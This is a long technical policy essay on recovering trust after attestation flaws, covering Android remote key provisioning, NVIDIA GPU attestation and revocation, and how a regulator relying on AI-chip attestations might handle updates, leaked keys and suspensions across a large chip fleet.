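Android phones face a similar problem on a larger scale. Google has required them to support attestation since Android 8.0 (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*). When a banking app has the phone create a key in its secure hardware, the phone returns a chain of certificates that describes the key. The bank checks this chain up to Google's root certificate. The attestation's trustworthiness depends on that root certificate (Android Developers, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*).

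In the original design, manufacturers installed the same attestation key in a whole batch of phones at the factory. This prevented apps from using the key to identify an individual phone, but as with Intel's EPID groups, a key extracted from one phone cast doubt on attestations from the whole batch. Manufacturers also had to keep the private keys secret in their factories, where they could leak before a phone was even sold.

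When a key leaked, Google revoked it and published the revocation in a list for relying parties. If 100,000 phones shared the key, revoking it could cut off 99,999 honest owners from services that required attestation. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that only the manufacturer could repair an affected phone. Google therefore had to either accept forged attestations or cut off honest customers.

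### Remote Key Provisioning

Google introduced Remote Key Provisioning as an option in Android 12 and made it compulsory in Android 13. It works as follows:

1. In the factory, each phone generates its own key pair in secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out only the public key and uploads it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its factory key.
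3. Google's server checks the signature against the uploaded public key and decides whether to issue certificates.
4. The phone receives the certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months, and uses a different attestation key for each app.
5. When the certificates expire or the supply of keys runs out, the phone makes another request.

This keeps the privacy of the old design without shared keys. Bires explains that the server that identifies the phone does not see its attestation keys, so Google cannot link a key to the phone that requested it. Each app gets a different key, so apps cannot recognise a phone by comparing keys. An attacker who breaks into one phone no longer obtains the key shared by a whole batch.

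### Revocation by refusing to renew

Suppose researchers disclose a flaw in a phone model on March 1, and Google immediately stops issuing certificates to phones with the flawed software. The last certificates, issued on February 28, expire by the end of April. After that, a bank rejects them even if it has never downloaded a revocation list, because the expiry date is in the certificate. Once an owner installs the update, the phone gets new certificates at its next request.

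A revocation list fails if verifiers do not refresh it, as TEE.fail's forgery bot demonstrated. Short-lived certificates require only that a verifier have a correct clock and enforce expiry dates. However, an attacker can use keys that are already certified for up to two months. Revocation lists remain useful because they can shorten this period for verifiers that check them.

Refusal also requires Google to know which software a phone is running. An attacker who has extracted the factory key could sign a request that falsely describes the phone as updated. Android's design documentation, in a copy hosted by e Foundation, describes a phased approach to this problem. In the first phase, the phone presents a single self-signed certificate. In later phases, it presents a chain of certificates that corresponds to the stages of its start-up, which gives the server better evidence of the software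 it started with.

If someone steals a phone's factory key, Google can block the matching public key on its own server. The thief then gets no new certificates, and banks do not have to do anything. As with a leaked PCK, however, somebody first has to notice the theft.

A new phone cannot attest until it has been online, and a phone that stays offline for more than two months runs out of valid certificates. Android keeps a supply of certified keys so that apps can obtain them while the phone is offline. A component called rkpd sets the size of the supply and may receive updates separately from the rest of the system, according to the documentation copied by OmniROM. A larger supply lets more apps obtain keys offline but does not extend the certificates' lifetime.

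The server also has to stay available, because a long outage would eventually stop attestation even on uncompromised phones. In normal operation, a billion phones renewing every 60 days would send about 190 requests a second if renewals were evenly spread, which is manageable. Estonia had much more trouble with fewer than a million cards, because their holders all had to renew for the first time in the same few days. Google could face a similar rush if it ever had to replace every certificate at once.

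### Two roots in 2026

In 2026, phones with Remote Key Provisioning began using a new root certificate based on elliptic curves. Google had announced in 2022 that it would eventually replace the old RSA root. Phones with factory keys still use the RSA root because their certificates came with them.

Relying parties now have to trust both the old and new roots. A bank that accepts only the old root will reject genuine new phones, whose owners can't fix the problem, while accepting only the new root shuts out older phones. Google publishes both roots online so that services can load them instead of hard-coding one.

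The bank also still needs the revocation list. An old phone does not have to return to Google for certificates, so Google cannot block a leaked factory key by refusing to renew its certificate. This weakness will last until services stop accepting phones with factory keys.

### What Intel and AMD lack

Estonia had a register of every cardholder, offices throughout the country and the legal power to suspend certificates. It could also send the repair directly to the card. Intel registers servers but has to deliver many fixes through board makers. Relying parties can still accept an out-of-date machine. AMD publishes minimum versions in its bulletins and leaves relying parties to enforce them.

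Google's advantage is that the phone itself must regularly renew its permission to attest. Intel also requires verifiers to fetch new collateral, but it continues to serve the old table for 12 months to those on default settings. AMD's certificates last seven years, and its server still issues them for old firmware. AMD creates these certificates on request, so it could in principle make them last two months and refuse to renew those for flawed versions. This would not require new chips, but customers who now store certificates for years would have to request new ones from AMD regularly.

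However, most Android phones get their updates from the manufacturer rather than Google, and some wait a long time for them. If Google refused certificates on the day a vulnerability was disclosed, it would lock out owners who had no update to install, much as strict enforcement by Intel locks out servers waiting for a BIOS update.

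## Recovery paths built into AI accelerators

NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a single GPU within about a day, because verifiers check with its servers whether each GPU's certificate has been revoked. But NVIDIA has not published a way to give that GPU a new identity. Its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that anyone who finds a revoked certificate in a GPU's certificate chain stop using the device and get a replacement.

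NVIDIA first built a TEE into its Hopper data-centre GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, talks, documentation and experiments with NVIDIA's driver, though some details are guesses.

### From the fused key to a verdict

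NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for the public half. The key never changes. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code checks and measures the first piece of updatable firmware, along with fuses that hold security settings. The GPU derives its attestation key from these measurements and a fused secret, then certifies the new key with its device identity key.

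Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections runs its analysis program on a rented GPU. Its verifier receives a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| NVIDIA's provisioning authority | The driver |
| GPU model | The driver |
| NVIDIA's root | The verifier's own copy |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

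The verifier then requests a signed report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA produces a signed file of these values for every version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that distributes the files lists what they cover, including hardware settings, firmware and the GPU's state while running, but not the hospital's own program. The hospital still needs a quote from the server's main processor as evidence of what program is running.

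Intel's tables accept any SVN that is high enough, whereas a GPU's measurements must match the values NVIDIA lists for that version. Exact matching catches small changes but can also reject sound hardware. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repaired faulty memory by burning fuses to switch off the bad channels. This changed the measurements, so these GPUs could fail attestation with drivers from 550.0 to 550.90.12. NVIDIA said the failures were not a security problem, but owners needed a newer driver to pass.

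### Revocation within a day

The verifier checks the certificates with NVIDIA's online status service, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, while Intel's verification collateral lasts 30 days. A verifier can avoid relying on old responses by querying NVIDIA's service every time. It can also include a random number in its request so that a dishonest cloud company cannot replay an earlier "good" response.

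According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service has covered H100 certificates since July 2023 and those for NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs to one another, since August 2024. The software described in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets an operator choose how long to cache the service's responses, but caching them for a month would bring back the delay that the service avoids.

NVIDIA can use the same service to withdraw a firmware version, because each file of reference values has its own certificate. It can revoke that certificate outright or put it on hold. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines the fields in a verification result, includes a warning for certificates on hold. The hospital could give the GPU a one-week grace period after this warning and keep using it while the cloud company updates the firmware.

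NVIDIA may also detect some key thefts that Intel would miss. NVIDIA's attestation services collect IP addresses and GPU identities, so a widely used stolen key could stand out.

Checking an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report depends on NVIDIA's servers. Intel offers a verifier that checks these reports locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An isolated data centre therefore cannot complete the normal checks without some route to the internet.

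### What an update can reach

An owner who installs every update still has the same boot code and device key:

| Part of the GPU | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|
| Boot code | No |
| Device identity key | No |
| VBIOS | Yes, the server's operator can install a new version |
| Firmware for the GPU's management processor | Yes, it comes with the driver |
| Attestation key | Yes, when the measured firmware changes |

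According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell have a dedicated security processor that starts from permanent code and checks the other firmware before that firmware can run. Some boards add a separate security chip, which also checks the security processor's firmware.

The driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine, so the hospital can update part of the GPU's firmware without waiting for the cloud company or a board maker. It cannot update the VBIOS this way, and the driver and VBIOS must be compatible. NVIDIA's driver release notes, *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, warn that the driver will not start on certain Hopper GPUs with an old VBIOS. If the hospital updates the driver first, it may lose the use of the GPU until the cloud company updates the VBIOS.

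Gu and colleagues could not find out how NVIDIA updates another security processor, SEC2. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as producing attestation reports, while an NVIDIA talk attributes them to the processor that starts first. These details do not matter to customers in normal operation, but after a flaw in SEC2 they could determine whether attestation keys were at risk and how quickly NVIDIA could deliver a fix.

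### Fuses that run out

NVIDIA's automotive chips store a minimum firmware version in fuses and block older versions, a method NVIDIA calls ratcheting. The Caliptra security block also uses fuses to block old firmware.

A chip can burn a fuse from 0 to 1 but cannot restore it. Take a chip with four fuses that burns one each time the manufacturer raises the minimum:

| Minimum version | Fuses | Raises left |
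|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 4 |
| 1 | 0001 | 3 |
| 2 | 0011 | 2 |
| 3 | 0111 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0 |

The manufacturer can still release version 5, and honest owners can install it. But the chip will always accept version 4, so an attacker can roll back to it. From then on, only verifiers can enforce an upgrade, by rejecting attestations from version 4.

Under any encoding, N fuses allow at most N raises, because each raise burns at least one fuse. Four fuses read as a binary number can represent every number from 0 to 15, but a chip in use cannot count through them, because going from 1 (0001) to 2 (0010) would require restoring the last fuse. It can go from 1 to 3 (0011), then to 7 (0111), then to 15 (1111), which again makes four raises from zero.

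If a manufacturer raised the minimum firmware version twice a year, as often as Intel aims to carry out TCB recoveries, and used one fuse each time, four fuses would last two years and sixteen would last eight. The manufacturer would do better to save the fuses for flaws that make reinstalling old firmware especially dangerous, and rely on attestation for other flaws.

On its automotive chips, NVIDIA burns the minimum version of its own firmware into fuses as a binary number during production, so N fuses can hold any value up to 2ᴺ − 1. Software cannot change this value later, so raising the minimum protects only chips that NVIDIA has not yet made. Cars already on the road keep the minimum set at the factory.

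Data-centre GPUs also have some protection against rollback, though its mechanism is less clear. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" on HGX Hopper systems, which are boards with several GPUs, once 1.8.0 is installed. This could mean that fuses block the rollback or only that NVIDIA will not help if it goes wrong. Fuses are at least plausible, because the driver release notes mention firmware that writes to one-time-programmable memory while a GPU is in use, though in that case to record wear.

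### A firmware flaw

Suppose researchers find a class A flaw in a GPU's first updatable firmware that lets a cloud administrator read the GPU's attestation key. NVIDIA releases a corrected version. Its measurement differs, so the GPU derives a new attestation key and certifies it with its device identity key. NVIDIA does not have to issue anything for the individual GPU, whereas Intel has to issue a new PCK certificate at the equivalent step for its CPUs. NVIDIA can then put the old version's reference values on hold and later revoke them.

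The stolen key still has a valid attestation certificate, signed by the GPU. NVIDIA probably cannot revoke only that certificate, because its status service covers the device identity above it, and revoking the device identity would also end use of the legitimate GPU. The attestation certificate contains an identifier for its firmware, and NVIDIA's verifier checks that the report contains the same identifier. But a thief could copy the old firmware's identifier into a forged report, so the verifier must also reject that identifier to stop the forgery.

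A bug in firmware that loads later is harder to recover from. If NVIDIA fixes only that firmware, the first piece of firmware to load may keep its old measurement, and the GPU may keep its old attestation key. To force a new key, NVIDIA would also have to change the first piece, even if it had no bug.

### A key stolen from one GPU

A class B attacker has extracted the device identity key from a particular GPU. The attack on memory connections that worked against server processors is hard to repeat on a Hopper GPU, because the GPU's memory sits inside the same package as the chip. NVIDIA relies on this and does not encrypt the memory. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package, because NVIDIA considers this too impractical.

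If someone did extract the key, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate, and verifiers with up-to-date revocation status would reject the GPU within about a day. This would work equally well against a thief and a dishonest owner, but it is harsher on an honest owner than Intel's remedy. The owner of a Xeon Scalable server can reset the platform keys and register the machine again, while NVIDIA advises the owner of a revoked GPU to replace it. New firmware would not help, because the GPU would certify its new attestation key with the same stolen device key.

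### A compromise of every GPU

The worst class C failure would be a flaw in the permanent boot code that let attackers read device identity keys remotely. No update would restore trust in those keys. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate for the whole GPU model, which would block forged attestations but also cause every genuine GPU of that model to fail attestation. It could also leave the certificate valid, but then nobody could tell forged attestations from genuine ones.

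A GPU whose key has been stolen could generate a new random key, but NVIDIA would have to know that the request to certify it came from the GPU. Signing the request with the old key wouldn't prove this, because the thief could do the same. Xeon servers avoid this problem after a PCK leaks because each processor has another hardware key, which the thief has not extracted, to authenticate the new platform keys. For a GPU without a second secret, someone trustworthy would have to visit the machine and read the new public key directly, much as some Estonians had to take their identity cards to a police office.

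A manufacturer could prepare for the leak of a chip's secret by burning a spare secret into each chip and recording the matching public key before sale. The hardware would block all access to the spare until the owner burned another fuse to activate it. After a leak, the manufacturer would first fix the flaw. The chip would then switch to the spare and use it to request a new certificate. Each spare works once, so a chip with two spares could recover from two leaks.

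A spare secret helps only if the manufacturer can first fix whatever exposed the original. If the flaw is in permanent boot code, an attacker could wait until the chip activates the spare and then steal that too. A spare would be more useful if the original had leaked from the manufacturer's records and the spare was not kept in the same place. NVIDIA's advice to replace revoked GPUs suggests that its current models have no spare, or at least none that owners can use.

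If someone stole one of NVIDIA's signing keys, the GPUs' own secrets would still be safe. A thief with the provisioning authority's key could certify GPUs that do not exist. NVIDIA could revoke the authority's certificate and certify the genuine GPUs again under a new one, if it had kept a list of their public keys. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a list for another kind of chip. The company that installs the keys would publish which public key belongs to which serial number. NVIDIA would also have to deliver the new certificates separately, because each GPU would still present its old one.

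Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could make GPUs run malicious firmware. But if the boot code measures that firmware correctly, the GPU gives it a different attestation key, and a verifier that accepts only known firmware will reject it. Buhren and Krachenfels had proposed the same approach for AMD's chips.

### The flaws NVIDIA has had to fix

The flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026 were much milder than these scenarios. The table lists those closest to secure boot or attestation. The first two rows cover data-centre systems, and the others smaller NVIDIA computers.

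| Public | Product | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | HGX Hopper | A server administrator could take over the GPU board's management controller | 1.6.0 |
| September 2025 | HGX and DGX Hopper | An attacker could set an unsafe level of debug access | After 1.7.1 |
| October 2025 | Jetson Orin, for robots and other devices | Faulty authentication in the start-up firmware | 35.6.3 |
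| November 2025 | DGX Spark, a desktop computer | A privileged user could reach protected areas of the chip | OTA0 |

The UAE Cyber Security Council rated the March flaw as high severity. It also listed a VBIOS flaw that let a customer renting the GPU disrupt its operation. Both flaws have the same fix.

The September flaw is the most relevant to attestation because debug access can let someone inspect or change a chip from within, and NVIDIA's verification results include whether a GPU's debugging functions are on. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) attributes the flaw to a misconfigured VBIOS and lists denial of service as the possible result. It doesn't mention stolen keys. GCVE (2025) describes the same problem in LS10, NVIDIA's switch chip. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* said that patches were available and that no attacks had been reported.

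In August, before this disclosure, NVIDIA (2025) made 1.8.0 the minimum firmware for confidential computing on the H100 and H200, so customers who followed the requirement already had a version without the flaw. The H20 and H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, had separate minimums. A relying party that accepts several models therefore needs a rule for each.

Version 1.6.0 closed the March flaws but could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up in Protected PCIe, a mode for using several GPUs together. NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 in its compatibility matrix to avoid this, but that version has the debug flaw. An owner who moved to 1.8.0 and ran into a new fault therefore could not safely go back to either version. AMD's SEV-SNP firmware, by contrast, lets an operator try a new version before committing to it.

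The flaws in DGX Spark, a desktop computer rather than a data-centre system, were more serious. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* lists fourteen flaws fixed in one update, several of them in the firmware that the rest of the system's security depends on. Another flaw followed in August 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), it scores 8.2 out of 10 and might let a privileged attacker run code or obtain information.

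The known fixes for these flaws are software and firmware updates. No mass re-keying of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs appears to have happened, so nobody has tested how the company, cloud operators and relying parties would handle one.

### The processor beside the GPU

The GPU's security also depends on the protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, because the driver there agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. Anyone who can read the virtual machine's memory can take those keys and decrypt the data traveling between the two, even if the GPU has no flaw. An attacker who has compromised the processor can also mislead the customer about which GPU is doing the work, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

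The hospital therefore has to wait for two recoveries, one for the GPU and one for the processor. NVIDIA could revoke a flawed firmware version today, but a verifier on Intel's default settings may accept a processor with known flaws for another 12 months. If a processor flaw needs a new BIOS, the hospital also has to wait for the board maker to release it, even if the GPU is up to date.

Running large AI models requires checking more devices. A Hopper server can give one virtual machine eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, so there are twelve sets of certificates and measurements to check in addition to the processor's quote. The GPUs in this setup exchange data with one another unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts these connections and whose GPUs release their session keys only after attestation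 succeeds.

Network hardware can have its own recovery path. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that BlueField-3 network processors have certificates containing hashes of their hardware configuration and firmware. A relying party that wants evidence about a whole rack must keep the rules for all these devices current.

False alarms also become more common as the number of devices grows. If each GPU in a 72-GPU rack had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing attestation, about half of racks would have at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 0.52). The hospital would need to decide in advance whether one failed GPU stops the whole job. If it ignored such failures, an attacker would need to compromise only one GPU to see part of the data.

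### Google's TPUs and Chinese accelerators

Much less is public about how other AI chips would recover from a vulnerability. Google operates most of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in its own data centres, so it can probably update or replace them without waiting for as many other companies. But outsiders have to rely more on what Google tells them about the machines.

Little public evidence shows whether Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend have a unique device key in each chip, how their makers would revoke a stolen key, or whether old firmware can be reinstalled after an update. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have designed TEEs for several kinds of accelerator, but those designs don't show that chips already on sale can attest. A relying party would need the manufacturer to document these functions, and ideally let outsiders test them, before it could plan a recovery.

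## A regulator facing a flaw in every deployed AI chip

Suppose a regulator relies on attestations from AI chips to check that developers follow its rules on training large models. Researchers then find a flaw in every deployed chip that lets the chip's owner forge these attestations. Unlike the hospital in the earlier sections, which could move its records to another server, the regulator cannot switch to other chips, because it has to oversee the ones that developers already own.

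### What the governance proposals cover

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If someone found a firmware flaw, users would have "no choice but to update". CNAS also recommends prizes for finding such flaws. Its summary does not explain what the regulator should do before a patch exists, or what happens if the flaw is in the security module that is supposed to enforce updates. Also in 2024, RAND researchers studied licences that a chip could check offline.

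Two 2025 reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA go into more detail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate security processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a protective enclosure. Each operating licence would specify the oldest firmware version that may run, so the issuer could force an update by raising that minimum. But if licences last three months, an owner could ignore the update for up to three months.

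The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), comes closest to the regulator's problem. It considers an international agreement under which chips enforce common rules and the major states must all sign any change. In one scenario, a state secretly finds a flaw that lets it quickly compromise a very large number of chips, then refuses to sign further changes, which would leave it the only state free of the rules. The report's short discussion of how an agreement could recover from such a shock is about trust between states. It does not cover the order in which owners should update their chips, or whether the chips may keep running until then.

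Other proposals deal with narrower parts of the problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses offline licences and ways for a chip to report its location. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines tampering during design and production, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with location verification and to report signs of tampering. A location check usually relies on a key in the chip. Someone who copied that key could leave a computer at the approved address to answer the checks while the chip ran elsewhere.

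### When the owner is the suspect

A cloud company normally wants its customers' attestations to succeed, and it loses business if it neglects updates. A regulator, however, may be checking the company that owns the chips, and that company may have broken the rules.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from open ones. A commercial developer would probably be covert and would have to tell only a few trusted employees about the cheating, but dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort, or thousands if it broke an agreement openly.

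These owners have unlimited physical access to their chips. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users of AMD and Intel TEEs have to trust the place where a machine runs, but for a regulator, that place belongs to the chip owner it is checking. The regulator therefore cannot rely on manufacturers' severity ratings to decide which flaws are urgent. A flaw that needs physical access may get a low score or no fix, and still be the one a rule-breaker is most likely to use.

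An operator endorsement, in which a data-centre company signs for its own machines, has a similar weakness. The company may be the suspect, or its government may secretly pressure it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

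An owner may also gain by not updating. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays an update until everyone else has installed it, so that only that state can break the new rules. A security fix creates the same incentive, because each honest owner who installs it makes the flaw more valuable to those who have not.

### Ten million chips to update

Suppose the regulator has 10 million chips on its register and researchers disclose a class A flaw, which firmware can fix. The fix is ready the same day, and owners update 1% of the fleet, or 100,000 chips, each day, finishing after 100 days. The number of unpatched chips falls steadily from 10 million to zero, averaging 5 million. Over 100 days, that is about 500 million chip-days of unreliable attestation, where a chip-day is one chip running unpatched for one day.

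The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 chips for 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. That is about 115,000 chip-days. To hide a training run of that size, an owner would need less than a four-thousandth of the total.

If owners update 5% of the 10 million chips each day, they finish in 20 days, and attestation is unreliable for about 100 million chip-days in total. Re-attestation is much easier to speed up than updating. Checking all 10 million chips in one day takes about 116 checks a second (10,000,000 ÷ 86,400), which a few ordinary servers could probably handle. The regulator should therefore focus on getting the updates installed.

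The fix may also take time to reach the owners. Board makers took a median of 52 days to release fixes for SGX flaws. If every owner of an AI chip had to wait that long before starting to update, the delay would add 520 million chip-days, more than the updating itself would add if 1% of the chips were updated each day.

Some updates will fail. Suppose 2% leave the chip on its old firmware until a technician repairs it, and technicians can repair 5,000 chips a day. At the slower pace, 2,000 updates fail each day and the technicians keep up. If 5% of the chips are updated each day, 10,000 updates fail daily. After 20 days, 100,000 chips are waiting for repair, and the technicians need another 20 days to clear them. Including repairs, the faster rollout still takes 40 days instead of 100, but the regulator would have to wait for those repairs before declaring the recovery complete.

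Chips that the regulator cannot reach are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of the fleet, or 100,000 chips, never attests again. Some are in storage or broken, and some owners may be lying about theirs. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, so the missing chips would be enough for six such clusters, even if the regulator had recovered the other 99% of the fleet.

A dishonest owner could also plausibly claim that chips that fail to respond are broken. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones, so the regulator cannot treat every such chip as a sign of cheating. It could require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. An owner who claimed that 5,000 chips had failed would then have to produce 5,000 broken ones. For chips that owners report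 as lost in transit, Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew the operating licence, which would make the chips useless to whoever has them.

### The same fleet with leaked keys

Now suppose the flaw belongs to class B, so anyone with physical access can extract a chip's attestation key and no update can stop them. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes per server processor. At that pace, extracting keys from 16,000 chips would take 4,000 hours, which 25 people working eight hours a day could complete in 20 working days. It is unclear whether such an attack would work on current AI chips, whose memory is harder to reach, but if it did, a large company or a state could easily afford the labor.

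The regulator can have the manufacturer revoke every key known to have leaked, perhaps within a day. The regulator worries most about owners who secretly extracted keys. To trust a doubtful chip again, an inspector has to examine it, watch it generate a new key and then seal it, in that order. The seal protects only a key created after the inspection, because the inspector cannot tell whether someone has already copied the old one.

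Suppose 500 inspectors can each process 50 chips a day, or 25,000 in total. If 8 million of the 10 million chips have been under reliable independent surveillance since installation, the inspectors need to visit only the other 2 million, which takes 80 days. If none have, visiting all of them takes 400 days. Chips that cannot generate a new identity, which may include NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs, would have to be replaced.

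In class C, the outcome depends on which secret leaked. If someone steals the key that signs the manufacturer's certificates, a manufacturer with a complete list of the chips' public keys could issue 10 million new certificates in about a day, although distributing them would take longer. If a flaw in the permanent boot code exposes the device keys to remote attackers, owners have to replace the chips unless each has a second secret that the flaw does not expose.

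Replacing the whole fleet would take years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older chip generation remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. They also allow one to four years for adding new security hardware to all the leading designs. Correcting one fault in the boot code might be quicker, but owners would still have to wait for factories to produce 10 million new chips.

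| Incident | Slowest step | Time | Chip-days of unreliable attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, 5% updated a day | Updating | 20 days | 100 million |
| Class A, 1% updated a day | Updating | 100 days | 500 million |
| Class B, 2 million doubtful chips | Inspection and new keys | 80 days | 80 million |
| Class B, every chip doubtful | Inspection and new keys | 400 days | 2 billion |
| Class C, flaw in the boot code | Replacement, assumed to take three years | 3 years | 5.5 billion |

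The two class B rows differ only because of surveillance that was in place before the flaw became known. Cameras installed afterwards would not shorten the list of doubtful chips.

### Who should know before the public

Before Foreshadow became public, Intel told other companies about it so that they could develop and install fixes. A regulator that did the same would be warning some of the companies it is supposed to check. A dishonest developer could use the weeks before public disclosure to extract keys or start a forbidden training run.

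Operators need some warning to update quickly. The regulator could announce that an urgent update will arrive on a certain date and require a restart, without describing the flaw. Operators could then reserve staff and plan how to move their work. They could not test the update on their own systems beforehand, so the regulator and manufacturer would need a test cluster with the most common server models. Once the update is out, attackers can compare the old and new firmware to work out what changed, so operators need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

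International agreements make the flaw harder to keep secret. If several states have to sign the update, they will want to know what it does, and their experts may recognise the flaw. If each recipient of the details had an independent 5% chance of leaking or misusing them before disclosure, the chance that at least one does so would be about 14% with three recipients and about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if only the manufacturer's home government knows, other states could reasonably suspect it of using the flaw in the meantime.

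Even if nobody on the list leaks the flaw, someone else could find it independently, as happened with Foreshadow. During the embargo, the regulator can at least increase its random inspections without revealing why.

### Deadlines or suspension

After disclosure, every unpatched chip either keeps running with unreliable attestation or stops. If owners can update only 1% of the fleet a day, there will be 500 million unpatched chip-days whatever the regulator decides. The regulator's policy determines how many of those days the chips are running and how many they are locked.

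Suppose the chips need operating licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and from the day of disclosure the regulator renews licences only for patched chips. Owners update chips in the order their licences expire.

| Length of licence | Chip-days running unpatched | Chip-days locked |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | 0 | 500 million |
| 7 days | 35 million | 465 million |
| 30 days | 150 million | 350 million |
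| 90 days | 450 million | 50 million |

Strictness also gives owners with locked chips a strong reason to update faster than 1% a day, a benefit the table leaves out. But the calculation also assumes the flaw does not let owners bypass the licence check. If it does, suspension locks honest owners' chips while dishonest owners keep using theirs.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback mode in which chips without current firmware could still work in small clusters or run approved programs, which would make a lockout less harmful. But Petrie and Aarne warn that if the fallback version has a flaw, nobody can patch that without the owner's cooperation either.

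Staggered deadlines can reduce the danger without faster updates. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million chips are in clusters large enough to train frontier models. If owners update chips in random order, these clusters account for 100 million of the unpatched chip-days. If owners update these clusters first, at the same 100,000 chips a day, they finish them in 20 days, and the clusters account for only 20 million. When Estonia renewed its identity cards, it started with the people who most needed a working card, whereas the regulator would start with the chips that could do the most harm.

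The argument for suspending the largest clusters immediately depends on how much a developer could do in a few weeks. Aarne and Petrie find it implausible at present that someone could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. An advantage gained over months is a more serious worry. DeepSeek and Meta each needed about eight weeks for the training runs described above, so a regulator that copied Intel's 12-month default would leave time for six such runs.

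Hurried updates can cause outages. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported no evidence that they were linked. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A regulator that forced a faulty update onto 10 million chips at once could cause a much larger outage. Updating 1% of each operator's chips first and waiting a day or two before updating the rest would catch many such faults with little delay.

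The regulator may have to make these decisions often, since Intel alone aims for two TCB recoveries a year. If 1% of chips are patched each day, the average chip waits 50 days for each fix. Two serious flaws a year would therefore leave it unpatched for 100 days. With more than about four, each recovery would start before the previous one had finished.

### What old attestations still prove

Suppose a developer attested in March that it had trained a model within the legal limit, and researchers disclosed the flaw in August. The regulator still has good evidence of when it received the statement, if it recorded the date independently. It has much weaker evidence that the statement is true, because the developer could have known about the flaw before the researchers did.

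*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sets a strict rule for a related case, a system that runs security checks on secret source code inside a TEE and issues a certificate of the result that others can rely on for a long time. After a TCB recovery, certificates from the old version fail verification, and the developer must rerun the checks on a repaired machine.

This is reasonable for a program that checks source code, but repeating every large training run would be far too expensive. The regulator could repeat a sample of each run instead. Suppose the developer saved the state of its model at 1,001 points, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. The regulator picks ten segments at random and has them rerun, at about 1% of the original cost. If the developer falsified a fifth of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

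The developer must have kept the training data and saved states, and given the regulator their cryptographic hashes in March. Otherwise it could invent a consistent record in August. The rerun must also reproduce the original closely enough for a discrepancy to be meaningful. Even then, it would not reveal a second training run that the developer never declared.

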